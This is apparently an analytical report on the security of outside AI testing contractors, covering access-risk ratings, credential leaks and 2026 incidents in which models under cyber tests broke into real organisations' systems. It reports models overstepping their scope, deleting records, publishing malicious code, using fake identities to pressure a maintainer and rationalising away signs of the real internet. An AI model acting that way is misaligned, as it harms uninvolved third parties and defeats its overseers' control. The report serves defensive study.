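As Hurel and colleagues define them, these severity levels describe how much a kind of access helps an attacker, not how likely an attack is or how many people it would hurt.

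The two rows below are near opposite ends of the study's overall ranking.

| Risk | Write access to model internals | Evaluation data and results |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Medium | Not applicable |
| Capability reconstruction | Not applicable | Medium |
| Model manipulation | High | Low |
| Jailbreak or safety bypass | High | Medium |
| Weaponisation | High | Low |
| Accidental exposure | Medium | High |
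| Credential compromise | Medium | Medium |
| Access persistence | High | Not applicable |

Write access lets a tester fine-tune the model, edit its weights or modify its safety controls. Hurel and colleagues consider it the most dangerous kind of access overall. Unlike a jailbreak, whose effect ends with the session, a change to the model affects everyone who uses it afterwards. Someone with write access could also insert a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger.

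The four high ratings probably overstate the danger in an ordinary test. When a contractor fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on the developer's servers, the changes reach the public only if the developer releases that copy, and the developer can delete it when the test ends. The risk of weaponisation remains, because a malicious tester could train the copy to stop refusing harmful requests and then ask it for help with them.

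Evaluation data and results include test questions, scores, records of successful attacks on the model's safeguards, and threat models, which describe how someone might use the model to cause harm. Hurel and colleagues rate this category among the least dangerous overall, along with ordinary querying of the model. They still rate the risk of accidental exposure as high, because a mistake could reveal sensitive findings and methods.

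The ranking is debatable even by the study's own ratings. Configuration, which covers system prompts and similar settings, has no high ratings, while evaluation data and querying have one each.

### Why the ranking does not fit weapons results

The only reason in the cell that rates weaponisation low is that threat models could help attackers choose targets. The cell does not mention a transcript in which a model gives working instructions for a weapon. By the study's definition, such a transcript should rate high, because it could be everything an attacker needs from the model.

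Part of the problem is that the matrix covers access that developers grant and has no clear place for a contractor's own findings. A model's answer begins as the output of a query, which the matrix rates medium for weaponisation and low for accidental exposure. Once the contractor files the answer, it becomes an evaluation result, which is rated low for weaponisation and high for accidental exposure. A stored answer about weapons is both dangerous and easy to expose by accident, and neither row describes that combination.

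An overall ranking also obscures the rating that matters most. If a biology contractor holds one transcript that would help someone make a pathogen, medium and low ratings elsewhere in the row do little to offset that danger. Hurel and colleagues say that the ratings are indicative and that users may change them to suit the context. A contractor that tests for weapons capabilities should change them, though one that tests only autonomy could reasonably accept the study's ranking.

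### Who is responsible for the controls

Hurel and colleagues also list controls against each risk, which they assign to the developer or to the developer and the contractor jointly, but never to the contractor alone.

| Type of control | Who is responsible | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | The developer, for all seven risks in the table of controls | Hardware security keys; credentials that expire automatically; environments that testers cannot export files from |
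| Procedural | Both parties for six risks, and the developer for capability reconstruction | Staff screening; security training; rules on storing and retaining transcripts |
| Contractual | Both parties, for all seven risks | Breach notification; destruction of data; a security check before access |

This table's seven risks include weaponisation but not model manipulation, which is odd because manipulation is one of the main reasons for rating write access so highly.

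Developers are the natural choice to manage many of the technical controls, since they run the models and issue the access keys. But a contractor has its own login system, servers and transcript database. OpenAI can require METR to use hardware keys, for instance, but METR has to install them and make sure staff don't keep credentials elsewhere. If both parties are responsible for a control, such as monitoring for unusual activity, each may assume the other is handling it, so the contract needs to name one of them.

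Hurel and colleagues propose a mandatory assessment of a contractor's "security posture" before it receives access. They don't specify who would carry out the assessment or what a contractor would need to pass, though they call for a joint security standard. The assessment would be more useful for catching contractors that lack basic controls than for catching lapses by individuals. METR already had its SOC 2 Type I report, and would probably have passed most checks of this kind, when thieves took an API key from a researcher's personal server in March 2026.

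Another proposal would require contractors to tell the developer about dual-use capabilities within a set number of hours of discovering them, though the study does not specify the number. A deadline is a good idea because a contractor might otherwise wait for complete results while the release date approaches. But it is hard to decide what counts as discovery. Automated grading might flag hundreds of answers, most of them harmless, and a specialist might need days to confirm the serious ones. If discovery meant confirmation, a contractor could put off the deadline by delaying the review. A brief warning after the first credible sign, followed by a fuller report after expert review, would avoid both problems.

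The agreement would also need a threshold for what must be reported, since almost any success in a cyber test is dual-use. Hurel and colleagues pair the duty to report with legal protection for good-faith research, which should make contractors less nervous about reporting.

### Weighing security against better tests

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues were more worried that tests would miss something because outsiders have too little access. In their view, deeper access reduces both false negatives, where a dangerous capability goes undetected, and false positives, where testers overestimate one. It also lets outsiders check a developer's claims, for example against full records of the developer's own tests.

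Some experts list four risks of giving outside testers access to a model: leaks of trade secrets, leaks of ways to bypass the safeguards, deliberate misuse by a tester, and demands on the developer's staff. They consider leaks unlikely and think existing measures can probably control the risks. These measures include keeping the model's weights on the developer's own servers and logging what each tester does.

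Charnock and colleagues conclude that grey-box access is clearly feasible for developers and "unlikely to pose significant security risks", but they also warn that it brings "more significant security risks" than black-box access. Both statements can be true if the safeguards work. The main evidence that they do is that banks, drug companies and other regulated businesses use similar ones. The paper does not measure how well they would work for AI testing.

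This conclusion also seems to conflict with the RUSI study. Charnock and colleagues include fine-tuning in grey-box access, while Hurel and colleagues count it as write access, the kind they rate most dangerous. Much of the conflict disappears if developers keep control of the fine-tuned copy, because the RUSI matrix puts fine-tuning through an interface in the same row as full control over a model's weights, although full control is far more dangerous.

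Charnock and colleagues also argue that the benefits of wider access may outweigh the drawbacks, since developers often agree to outside assessments that no law requires. Their agreement shows only that some assessments are worthwhile for developers. Developers have less reason to consider harm to others, such as a company whose systems a model breaks into during a test.

Their most practical suggestion is to combine different kinds of access. A developer worried about trade secrets could offer deeper access to the model while disclosing less about how it was trained. If time is short, the developer could partly compensate by providing log-probabilities. Such trades have limits because some backdoors are very hard to find by prompting alone, however much the developer discloses about the training data.

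The choice may become harder as models improve. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a June 2026 commentary, argues that testers will need more access to more sophisticated models. It also describes how a government can override any arrangement between a developer and its testers. On 12 June, the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Read literally, the order would have covered foreign testers too. Anthropic suspended access for all its customers.

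### RAND's levels of attack and defence

Earlier work on AI security focused on the theft of model weights. RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies, and identified 38 ways to steal the weights. It also defined five levels of attacker, with a matching security level for each.

| Level | Attacker | Approximate resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
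| 2 | Professional opportunist | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or one insider with far fewer resources but valuable access |
| 4 | Leading state-backed group on a standard operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top state on one of its highest priorities | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

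RAND says a system at security level 3 can probably stop attackers up to level 3. For level 5, it says only that an organisation could plausibly claim to stop most attacks.

Most testing contractors never hold weights, so they cannot simply adopt these levels as a standard. But RAND counts vendors with access to information as a possible route for attackers, and at level 3 it expects the security of a developer's supply chain to match the developer's own. By that reasoning, a developer protecting its weights from criminals and insiders should not give the weights to a contractor prepared only for opportunistic attackers.

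*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a successor report, fits contractors' situation more closely. It applies the same five levels to techniques and know-how, which people can give away in conversation. The report draws on consultations with 20 experts, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten separately, and lists 44 ways an adversary could obtain this knowledge.

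The experts were most concerned about human sources, including employees who reveal too much in casual conversation. They also thought that even the weakest attackers could exploit exposed credentials and misconfigured systems, because these routes depend mostly on the defender's mistakes. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend, as the main defence, dividing up knowledge so that few people have all of it, much as METR does with its information barriers.

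Neither set of levels is binding. Another RAND report, on getting developers to follow security standards, studied sectors such as nuclear power and health care and concluded that compliance depends partly on verification and enforcement. The RUSI controls would need both verification and enforcement to have much effect on contractors.

### How far to trust the ratings

Expert workshops are a good way to collect possible failures that no single organisation has seen. They can also show where specialists agree. RAND's experts gave fairly similar answers about what weaker attackers could do, but differed much more about what powerful states could do. They broadly agreed that insiders were a serious risk.

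RAND was also stricter about evidence than the RUSI study. It searched for a real attack of each type and disregarded experts who called an attack infeasible when there were known cases of it. The RUSI study does not report the individual ratings or the number of experts behind each cell, so a medium rating could mean that everyone chose medium or that half chose high and half low.

The matrix cites published research for some cells. For write access, it cites experiments in which researchers built backdoors into models or removed their safety training. These show that the harm is technically possible, but not that any outside tester has caused it. The row for evaluation results and the column for credential compromise have no citations. The evidence is therefore best for write access, which contractors seldom receive, and weakest for the credentials and results they handle all the time.

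The field is small, and its experts often work for organisations that grant or receive access. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* notes that its chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-authored the 2024 RAND report. These experts know the subject well but have an interest in which standards developers and governments adopt. They can also make mistakes. According to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular, and the developers blamed a misconfiguration.

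The 2026 incidents provide evidence the workshops did not have, and they point to a specific gap in the RUSI matrix. The row for the test environment covers API credentials and network access. Hurel and colleagues mark credential compromise and accidental exposure as not applicable in that row, although another of their tables links this kind of access to credential compromise. METR lost an API key, and Irregular admits in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that models under test had internet access by mistake. Both cells should probably be rated high.

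The warnings that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues collected about exposed credentials and misconfiguration have held up better. But their experts were concerned with outsiders breaking in to steal secrets, not with models getting out, as happened at Irregular. The RUSI study has the same limitation. It also excluded government testers, which now looks like a significant omission because the UK's AISI had its own incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 pursued an unauthorised attack.

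Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents, or about one in 47,000 runs. This rate is a poor guide to the risk of the next test because all three incidents involved Irregular's test environment, and a single configuration mistake can affect thousands of runs at once. The rate should be much lower for a contractor with a properly sealed environment, and could be much higher for one with an open connection and a more capable model.

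## Cases of stolen credentials and leaked access

In the spring of 2026, someone stole an API key from METR, attackers searched METR's public systems for a way in, and a group of outsiders reportedly reached a restricted Anthropic model through one of Anthropic's vendors. Information from a breach at Mercor, a training data supplier, reportedly helped the group. METR is the only organisation in these cases known to be a testing contractor. Two older leaks, from the data supplier Surge AI and from Meta's release of a model to researchers, involved similar weaknesses.

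| Case | Source of the leak | Testing contractor? | Most sensitive thing outsiders reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, March 2026 | A researcher's personal server | Yes | A working key to public models |
| METR, May 2026 | A public website | Yes | Nothing unpublished, METR believes |
| Mercor, March 2026 | A supplier of training data | No | Customers' data and possibly details of their projects |
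| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | An unnamed vendor to Anthropic | Unclear | A restricted model with strong hacking abilities |
| Surge AI, 2025 | A supplier of training data | No | Working instructions for its staff |
| LLaMA, 2023 | Probably an approved researcher | No | Complete model weights |

### METR, March 2026: a key on a personal server

A METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal server rented from Amazon. The server held an API key for METR's general account, which gives access to models that any customer can use. The researcher had no access to pre-release models or to developers' secrets.

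The researcher had deliberately put the server on the public internet, behind a Google login. But the application was "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI tool had written most of it, and it contained a flaw that silently switched off the login check. When the check failed, the application let everyone in instead of locking everyone out. It stayed open for several days.

METR has not identified the attacker. It suspects someone who looks for new AI websites that might contain keys, in which case the attacker probably had no particular interest in METR.

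The attacker stole the key, set up lasting access to the server and used the key for three weeks, consuming credits worth about $600,000. METR had received the credits free from the developer, so the figure is their commercial value and not money that METR lost, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*.

A bill of that size would normally attract attention, but METR was not paying for the credits. It therefore had no budget to exceed, and it could not set a spending limit on this kind of key. Its staff were also used to heavy traffic, because evaluations send models enormous numbers of requests. Tests of pre-release models produce many spurious error messages about usage limits, so researchers had little reason to take a few more as a sign of theft. Some users of METR's internal dashboard also could not see the requests that had run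 into those limits.

None of these reasons depends on the key being for public models, so a thief with a key to a reduced-safeguard model might have gone unnoticed for just as long, although a small evaluation team could perhaps recognise more easily that the traffic wasn't its own. The developer could presumably see the traffic too, but METR's account mentions no warning from the developer and says that METR itself realised the extra usage was not part of an evaluation.

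Least privilege limited the damage. The key gave access only to public models, so the attacker faced the same safeguards as a paying customer, and the researcher's other accounts did not give access to anything sensitive. METR and its security consultants, Calif, found no sign that the attacker had compromised anything beyond the key.

A developer could not have learned about this server from METR's SOC 2 report, because the audit covered only the platform METR runs its evaluations on. A Type II audit of the same platform would probably have missed the server too. An auditor could at most have checked whether METR had a rule against keeping its keys on personal machines and whether staff knew about it.

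After discovering the theft, METR cut off all the researcher's access, kept a copy of the server for investigators, replaced the credentials, wiped the researcher's laptop and alerted the developer. Researchers now need a security review before they put an application on the public internet. METR has added spending alerts to its keys "where possible", which suggests some keys still have none.

### METR, May 2026: sensitive transcripts behind a public website

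METR's second incident involved more sensitive material. METR publishes some of its transcripts through a website, and the database behind it also held unpublished results. These should have come only from public models, but the database mistakenly included some outputs that METR classes as sensitive, a category that covers private models' answers and hidden chains of thought.

METR had also accidentally let website visitors query the database. Queries returned only public data by default, but a bug let visitors bypass that restriction. Neither mistake alone would have exposed the sensitive outputs.

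In early May, someone tipped METR off that hackers were targeting it. The hackers seemed to want money and may have been looking for access to frontier models. They used AI agents heavily to search METR's public systems for weaknesses, and tried to log in to staff accounts and trick staff into helping them. They also tested, in passing, a part of the website that had a bug, but it was an independent security researcher who found the bug, reported it to METR and received a bounty.

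METR believes the attackers took nothing unpublished. To get the sensitive transcripts, they would have had to find the bug, use it, pick out the right files and download them without causing a single error message. The argument is persuasive, but it depends on the quality of METR's logs. METR says it has since increased its logging of database queries, so the records from early May may have been incomplete.

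After the tip, METR turned off nearly all its public services and its own staff's access to sensitive data while it worked out how far the attack had gone. This was sensible, though disruptive for a contractor that may have less than a week to test a model. A few days later, METR put the faulty part of the website back online without noticing the bug. The attackers did not try it again, so the outcome was partly luck.

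METR's own monitoring seems to have contributed little to the two most important discoveries. METR learned from a tip that it was a target, and a stranger told it that its database was open. Bug bounties are therefore probably good value for a small contractor, because they give outside researchers a reason to look for such bugs and report them.

METR now runs its public websites in an environment separate from its internal systems, so a similar mistake should no longer expose internal data. It has also shut down old systems it did not need. METR describes both incidents as near misses.

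### Mercor, March 2026: a breach through shared software

Mercor, which is not a testing contractor, recruits specialists in fields such as medicine and law to produce data for training AI models, and its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026). Investors had valued it at $10 billion. It held personal data about the people it recruited, as well as its customers' datasets and project information.

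The Mercor breach began when attackers added code that stole credentials to LiteLLM, a third-party, open-source library that connects applications to AI services. Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected.

It is less clear who ended up with Mercor's data. The Record reported that a group called TeamPCP was thought to be behind the attack on LiteLLM, while another group, Lapsus$, claimed to have obtained hundreds of gigabytes of Mercor's data. Particle.news' *Meta Halts Work With Mercor After Breach Tied to LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack* reported that Lapsus$ claimed to be selling about four terabytes. Extortion groups have a reason to exaggerate how much data they hold.

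Early reports that the thieves had taken customers' datasets and details of secret AI projects were unconfirmed. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) suggested that the stolen material might include developers' training methods. Three weeks later, a member of the group that had gained access to Claude Mythos Preview said that details from the Mercor breach had helped them find it, which gave the reports some support.

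Mercor said it had moved promptly to contain the breach and hired outside investigators. These steps may have stopped further theft, but they could not recover the data already copied. Meta paused its work with Mercor. OpenAI continued its projects while checking whether the breach had exposed its training data, and Anthropic also investigated. A class action lawsuit covering more than 40,000 people followed.

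Testing contractors could suffer a similar breach. Many compare models from several developers, and a library like LiteLLM makes it easy to connect to all of them. Such software handles the API keys, so tampering with it could expose the contractor's keys for every developer at once. A contractor can reduce the risk by checking updates before installing them and keeping the keys for pre-release models out of software it uses for routine work.

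### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026: access through a vendor

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from the public because it was so good at hacking. In testing, it had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026). Anthropic gave access to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and Google, so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar tool.

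Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private Discord channel had gained access to the model on the day it was announced, two weeks before the article. The channel's members look for information about unreleased models. One member told Bloomberg how they got in, and the group backed up the claim with screenshots and a live demonstration.

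The group guessed the model's online address from the format Anthropic had used for other models, with help from the Mercor breach. The member who spoke to Bloomberg also had permission, through contract work for another company, to use Anthropic's models and its software for evaluating them.

Guessing the address should not have been enough to reach Mythos without a login that worked for it. The Decoder reported that the group used the member's own credentials. If so, the most likely explanation is that the member's permission covered more models than the job required. Anthropic has not confirmed this. The Next Web called the incident a vendor security failure as much as a failure to govern the model. But developers normally decide which models an account can open, so Anthropic probably shares the responsibility. A permission check for each model, like the one in METR's proxy, would have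 stopped someone who knew the address but had no reason to use Mythos.

The vendor's exact work is unclear. According to the extract in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, Bloomberg withheld the name of the company that had employed the member, citing security, and said only that the work involved evaluating Anthropic's models. That could mean testing for dangerous capabilities or rating a model's answers to help Anthropic improve them, which is much more common contract work. Anthropic referred only to a "third-party vendor environment". The incident is therefore not a proven failure by a testing contractor, but it is relevant to such contractors because both kinds of work can require accounts with access to unreleased models.

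The group used Mythos regularly, and the member said the group could also access many other unreleased Anthropic models. The member also said the group built simple websites and avoided cybersecurity prompts so that Anthropic would not notice. Anthropic's monitoring, or the fear of it, may therefore have discouraged the most dangerous use of the model. But it did not reveal the unauthorized use, since harmless requests from an approved account look normal.

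The group's own restraint seems to have limited the damage more than any security control did. In *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, said that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, which made a leak almost inevitable. He also said that China must already have breached the model, but offered no evidence beyond how easily the group had got in. Fortune had already learned of Mythos before its launch, from details left in a publicly accessible database.

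Anthropic does not appear to have published the outcome of its investigation. On 22 April it told PYMNTS (*Anthropic Investigates Uninvited Access to Mythos AI Model*) that it had found no evidence of activity beyond its third-party vendors or of any effect on its own systems. The group reportedly still had access then. VKTR noted that Anthropic had not confirmed whether it knew exactly how the group got in, whether it had cut off the access, or whether anyone had used the model's hacking abilities.

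It is also unclear what Anthropic changed. In June it offered Mythos to 150 more organisations, bringing the total to about 200, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Anthropic evidently did not see the leak as a reason to stop sharing the model. But if Lindner is right that each new partner makes a leak more likely, controls on individual accounts matter more now than they did in April.

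### Surge AI and LLaMA

Surge AI hires large numbers of people to write and rate answers for AI developers. In July 2025, Business Insider reported that Surge had left a document about its work for Anthropic open to anyone with the link. The document listed websites that workers should use or avoid when helping to improve Claude. There is no public evidence that anyone used it to gain access to a model. Surge closed access to the document after Business Insider asked about it, and Anthropic said it had not known the document existed.

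The mistake did little harm, mainly because the contents were mildly embarrassing and not dangerous. A biology contractor that shared a test's marking scheme in the same way could expose the answers to some of the hardest problems in making a pathogen. METR's rule that staff must mark a document before sharing it outside the organisation is meant to prevent this kind of accident.

The LLaMA leak was much harder to contain. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied and agreed not to use them commercially. About a week later, someone posted the weights on a public file-sharing network. Meta did not publicly identify the person, but an approved researcher was the likely source.

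Meta asked websites to remove copies of the leaked models, with little success. The damage was limited mainly because the models were weak by today's standards, and many people used them for legitimate research. Meta then largely gave up on restricting access, and in July 2023 it let almost anyone download the successor, Llama 2. A developer whose model is too dangerous to release can't do this, so it has good reason to keep the weights on its own servers during outside tests.

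### Routes of failure and missing rates

The incidents in the 2026 reports involved a personal server, a public website, a shared library and a contractor's account. None of the reports describes an attacker breaking METR's hardware-backed login or stealing weights from a developer's servers. A developer that examines only a contractor's main evaluation platform will therefore miss several of the routes that outsiders have used or tried.

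The Mercor and Mythos cases also suggest that a leak can matter even if it contains no passwords. The format of a web address is trivial on its own, but it became useful to someone who already had an account. Contractors should consider this when deciding which technical details are harmless enough to leave in shared documents.

A developer cannot use these few reports to estimate how likely the next contractor is to lose a key, because there is no public count of testing contractors, the keys they hold or the tests they run. METR had two notable incidents within three months. That could mean its security was poor, or that it attracts more attackers than other contractors and is more willing to write about the incidents.

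The record is also probably missing thefts that involved little usage. The person who stole METR's key used $600,000 of credits and still went undetected for weeks. Someone who stole a similar key and sent only a few hundred carefully chosen requests might never have been caught, but those requests could do more harm if the key gave access to a model with reduced safeguards.

Public databases of AI incidents do not solve this problem. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that uses AI to classify events from press articles. OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026) classes the Mercor breach as having caused actual harm. OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* classes the Mythos access as a "hazard", because the article behind the entry described no actual harm. A count of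 only the monitor's "incidents" would therefore leave out the Mythos case, in which outsiders reached a restricted model.

Whether an incident becomes public depends heavily on who finds out and what they stand to lose. METR chose to publish its incidents, after showing the text to several of the AI companies it works with and making minor wording changes at their request. It did not name the developer whose credits the thief had used. The Mythos access became public because a member of the group talked to a journalist, and the vendor is still anonymous. Journalists also revealed the Surge document.

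A contractor that publishes a failure may lose work to a competitor that has disclosed nothing, and its confidentiality agreement may prevent it from explaining which model was at risk. Developers have similar reasons to keep quiet about a contractor's mistake, especially if their own permissions contributed to it. Choosing contractors by their number of published incidents would therefore penalise METR for its openness. A developer would learn more by asking each candidate, in confidence, for its log of incidents and near misses, and should be suspicious if a contractor that has handled sensitive models for years says its log is empty.

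## Cases of tests that reached real systems

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed that models Irregular was testing for them had broken into the systems of organisations that had no part in the tests. Irregular says it has no evidence that anyone breached a customer's systems or leaked a customer's data, so it seems to have harmed outsiders without exposing the developers' secrets.

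Secrecy mainly protects the developer and anyone a thief might later attack, while containment protects outsiders who signed no agreement and may not know a test is taking place. The controls for one do little for the other. For example, METR's hardware keys and information barriers keep people out of its systems, but they would not stop a model METR itself had started from attacking someone else's website.

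Containment matters more as models improve, because a weak model with an open internet connection can do little damage. Cyber tests are especially risky because contractors run them thousands of times with the safeguards lifted, so even a rare failure is likely to happen eventually.

### Irregular's open connection

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve hidden information. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but the machines they were using had a live connection.

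Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in six runs, which the company found by searching 141,006 runs. The search missed a set of transcripts from other tests that also had internet access. Anthropic came across these transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January 2026.

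| Model | Runs | Effect on outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Took credentials and user data from one company and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran, and entered a security company's database |
| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into third parties' systems |

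In July, Anthropic said that Opus 4.7 had reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's live data. Anthropic did not report the deleted records until the September assessment, in which it also disclosed the January incident. By then it had searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity, and had found no other case as severe.

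OpenAI (2026) reported that the same misconfiguration had let a model break into a real website, where it found and used credentials for running the site. Irregular had found no effect beyond the site's own data. According to The Record, Meta also confirmed in early August that Irregular was involved in an incident. Meta said Irregular had misconfigured its systems. If so, the cybersecurity newsletter Risky Bulletin's description of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 as having "broke out" of the test environment is misleading.

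### Why the tests got out

Anthropic blamed the open connection on a misunderstanding with Irregular. Neither company's first account explains exactly what each thought the other had arranged. Either company could have found the mistake before the tests began by checking whether the machines could reach an outside address.

The prompts made the mistake more dangerous. They included a statement that the model had no internet access, but no rule against using the internet and no limit on where the model could look for the hidden information. A model that reached a real website therefore had some reason to treat it as part of the simulation. Anthropic thinks a clear statement of which systems were in scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet.

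In one scenario, the fictional target had the same name as a real company. Irregular normally checks for such overlaps, but it missed this one because the real domain was not widely known. The domain lacked several common protections, and Irregular says most frontier models could easily exploit it.

Irregular traces the problem to this single scenario, but Anthropic says its first three incidents each involved a different one. All of the break-ins involved the open connection, but if Anthropic is right, choosing a better name would have prevented only some of them.

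No one detected the attacks in time to stop them. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests live, but it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. As a result, it did not find the January incident until about seven months later. The first two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything either.

Irregular argues that such incidents are hard to spot. They occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and ordinary security tools flag most of what a model does in a hacking test because the test consists of attacks. This does make individual actions hard to judge, but if a test is supposed to be offline, any connection to an outside system is a sign of trouble, and software can detect it without judging whether the model's behaviour is legitimate.

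### How far the models were to blame

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' training. In September, it concluded that it had relied too heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. It now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which models explained away evidence that they were on the real internet, and partly to recklessness in pursuing the task.

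Anthropic was most concerned about Mythos 5, which repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Researchers reran parts of its test with stronger evidence that the internet was real. The model wrote that it was more likely to cause harm, but it still took offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

The internal research model stopped after concluding that its target was real. But when Anthropic reran the test from various points, the model usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped only by luck. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models may have acted this way less often because they correctly treated the exercise as a simulation. Even so, a contractor can't rely on a model to notice a mistake in the test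 environment and stop.

METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents. Its agreement with Anthropic gives it transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information with it. The agreement lasts eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. METR depends on Anthropic for model access in its other work, but it should be able to check Anthropic's revised explanation much more thoroughly than a reader of the published transcript could.

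### The UK AI Security Institute's deliberate connection

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) is not a testing contractor, but it runs similar tests on models with reduced safeguards. In late July 2026, it was comparing two cyber ranges (simulated networks for hacking exercises) by running seven models on them, 122 times in total. It had given the models access to the open internet so that they could download tools and work under conditions closer to a real attacker's.

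AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. If each run involved one model, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. This rate can't be compared with the much lower one from Anthropic's review, because Anthropic's figure covers many different exercises, while AISI's comes from a hard task with a connection that the models knew they could use.

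In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused. Agents also tried to deceive other people and left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. OpenAI says Sol reused a credential that another developer's agent had left in public.

AISI has found no real-world harm from the agents' actions, although some of them had limited effects outside the test. It acknowledges that several cases came close to causing harm and that avoiding it depended on people being alert. The agents never broke out of the sandbox that separates them from AISI's other systems, but the sandbox did not protect the people they could contact over the internet.

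On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff started reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within about an hour they had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines. But the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July, so it had gone unnoticed for up to three days.

| | Irregular | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Open by mistake | Open by choice |
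| Instructions | Said there was no internet access | Named the networks to attack, but did not say how to use the internet |
| Discovery | Search of old transcripts | Alert about unusual traffic |
| Longest known delay | About seven months | About three days |
| Effects | Stolen credentials and data, deleted records | No real-world harm found |

The two cases need different remedies. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, warned that treating this summer's incidents as the same kind of failure would lead to the wrong fixes. Irregular could have found its mistake with a single check of its network. AISI already knew that the connection was open, so it needed to reconsider whether the access was still safe, limit it, and monitor how the agents used it. AISI admits that it had accepted this risk with earlier models and did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved.

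In some runs of AISI's task, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without exceeding the intended scope. AISI does not think this fully explains the agents' behavior, because they also exceeded that scope in runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

### Trajectory Labs, October 2026

The problem continued after the summer's reforms. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported three events in October 2026 during a test by Trajectory Labs. In *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, Epoch AI states that agents probed its site for weaknesses and impersonated staff, but accessed no private data.

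This was an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and not a test of hacking ability. The October events suggest that contractors should decide how strictly to contain a model by what it can do and what it can reach, whatever the purpose of the test, even though they might reasonably expect a test to be safer when nobody has asked the model to break into anything.

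### Duties that follow

Anthropic has published the most specific rules for preventing these failures. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company has asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of pre-release models after the incidents and resumed them with these practices in place. OpenAI said in August that it would review its own approach, including scope, isolation, monitoring and stop conditions.

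A contractor's first duty is to set the scope in writing. Anthropic wants every prompt to list the targets, the permitted actions and the network boundaries, with the boundaries phrased as instructions. If someone has left a connection open, "you should not access the internet" still makes sense, but "you do not have internet access" is false and may mislead the model. The contractor and developer also need to agree on the scope, so that both know whether the test is meant to be online and who is responsible for closing the connection.

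The model also needs a permitted way to end its task. Anthropic asks contractors to confirm beforehand that each challenge is solvable, because agents often look for other approaches when a target is offline or a task is impossible. The January incident suggests also giving the model a way to give up, since the early version of Opus 4.6 attacked third parties after it could not abort its task.

Under Anthropic's rules, a cyber test should by default have no outside connection except to the model, and the contractor should check this before every evaluation. API keys should stay outside the test environment, which makes it harder for a model to expose them. Irregular plans to recheck the names of fictional targets before each run, because people register new domains all the time.

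Anthropic also wants contractors to have the model under test try to escape the sandbox before the real evaluation begins. They should do this without internet access, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. The exercise could reveal flaws that a human engineer would miss, but it takes time. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation, so it would need to do much of the preparation with an older model before the new one arrives, or ask for a longer engagement.

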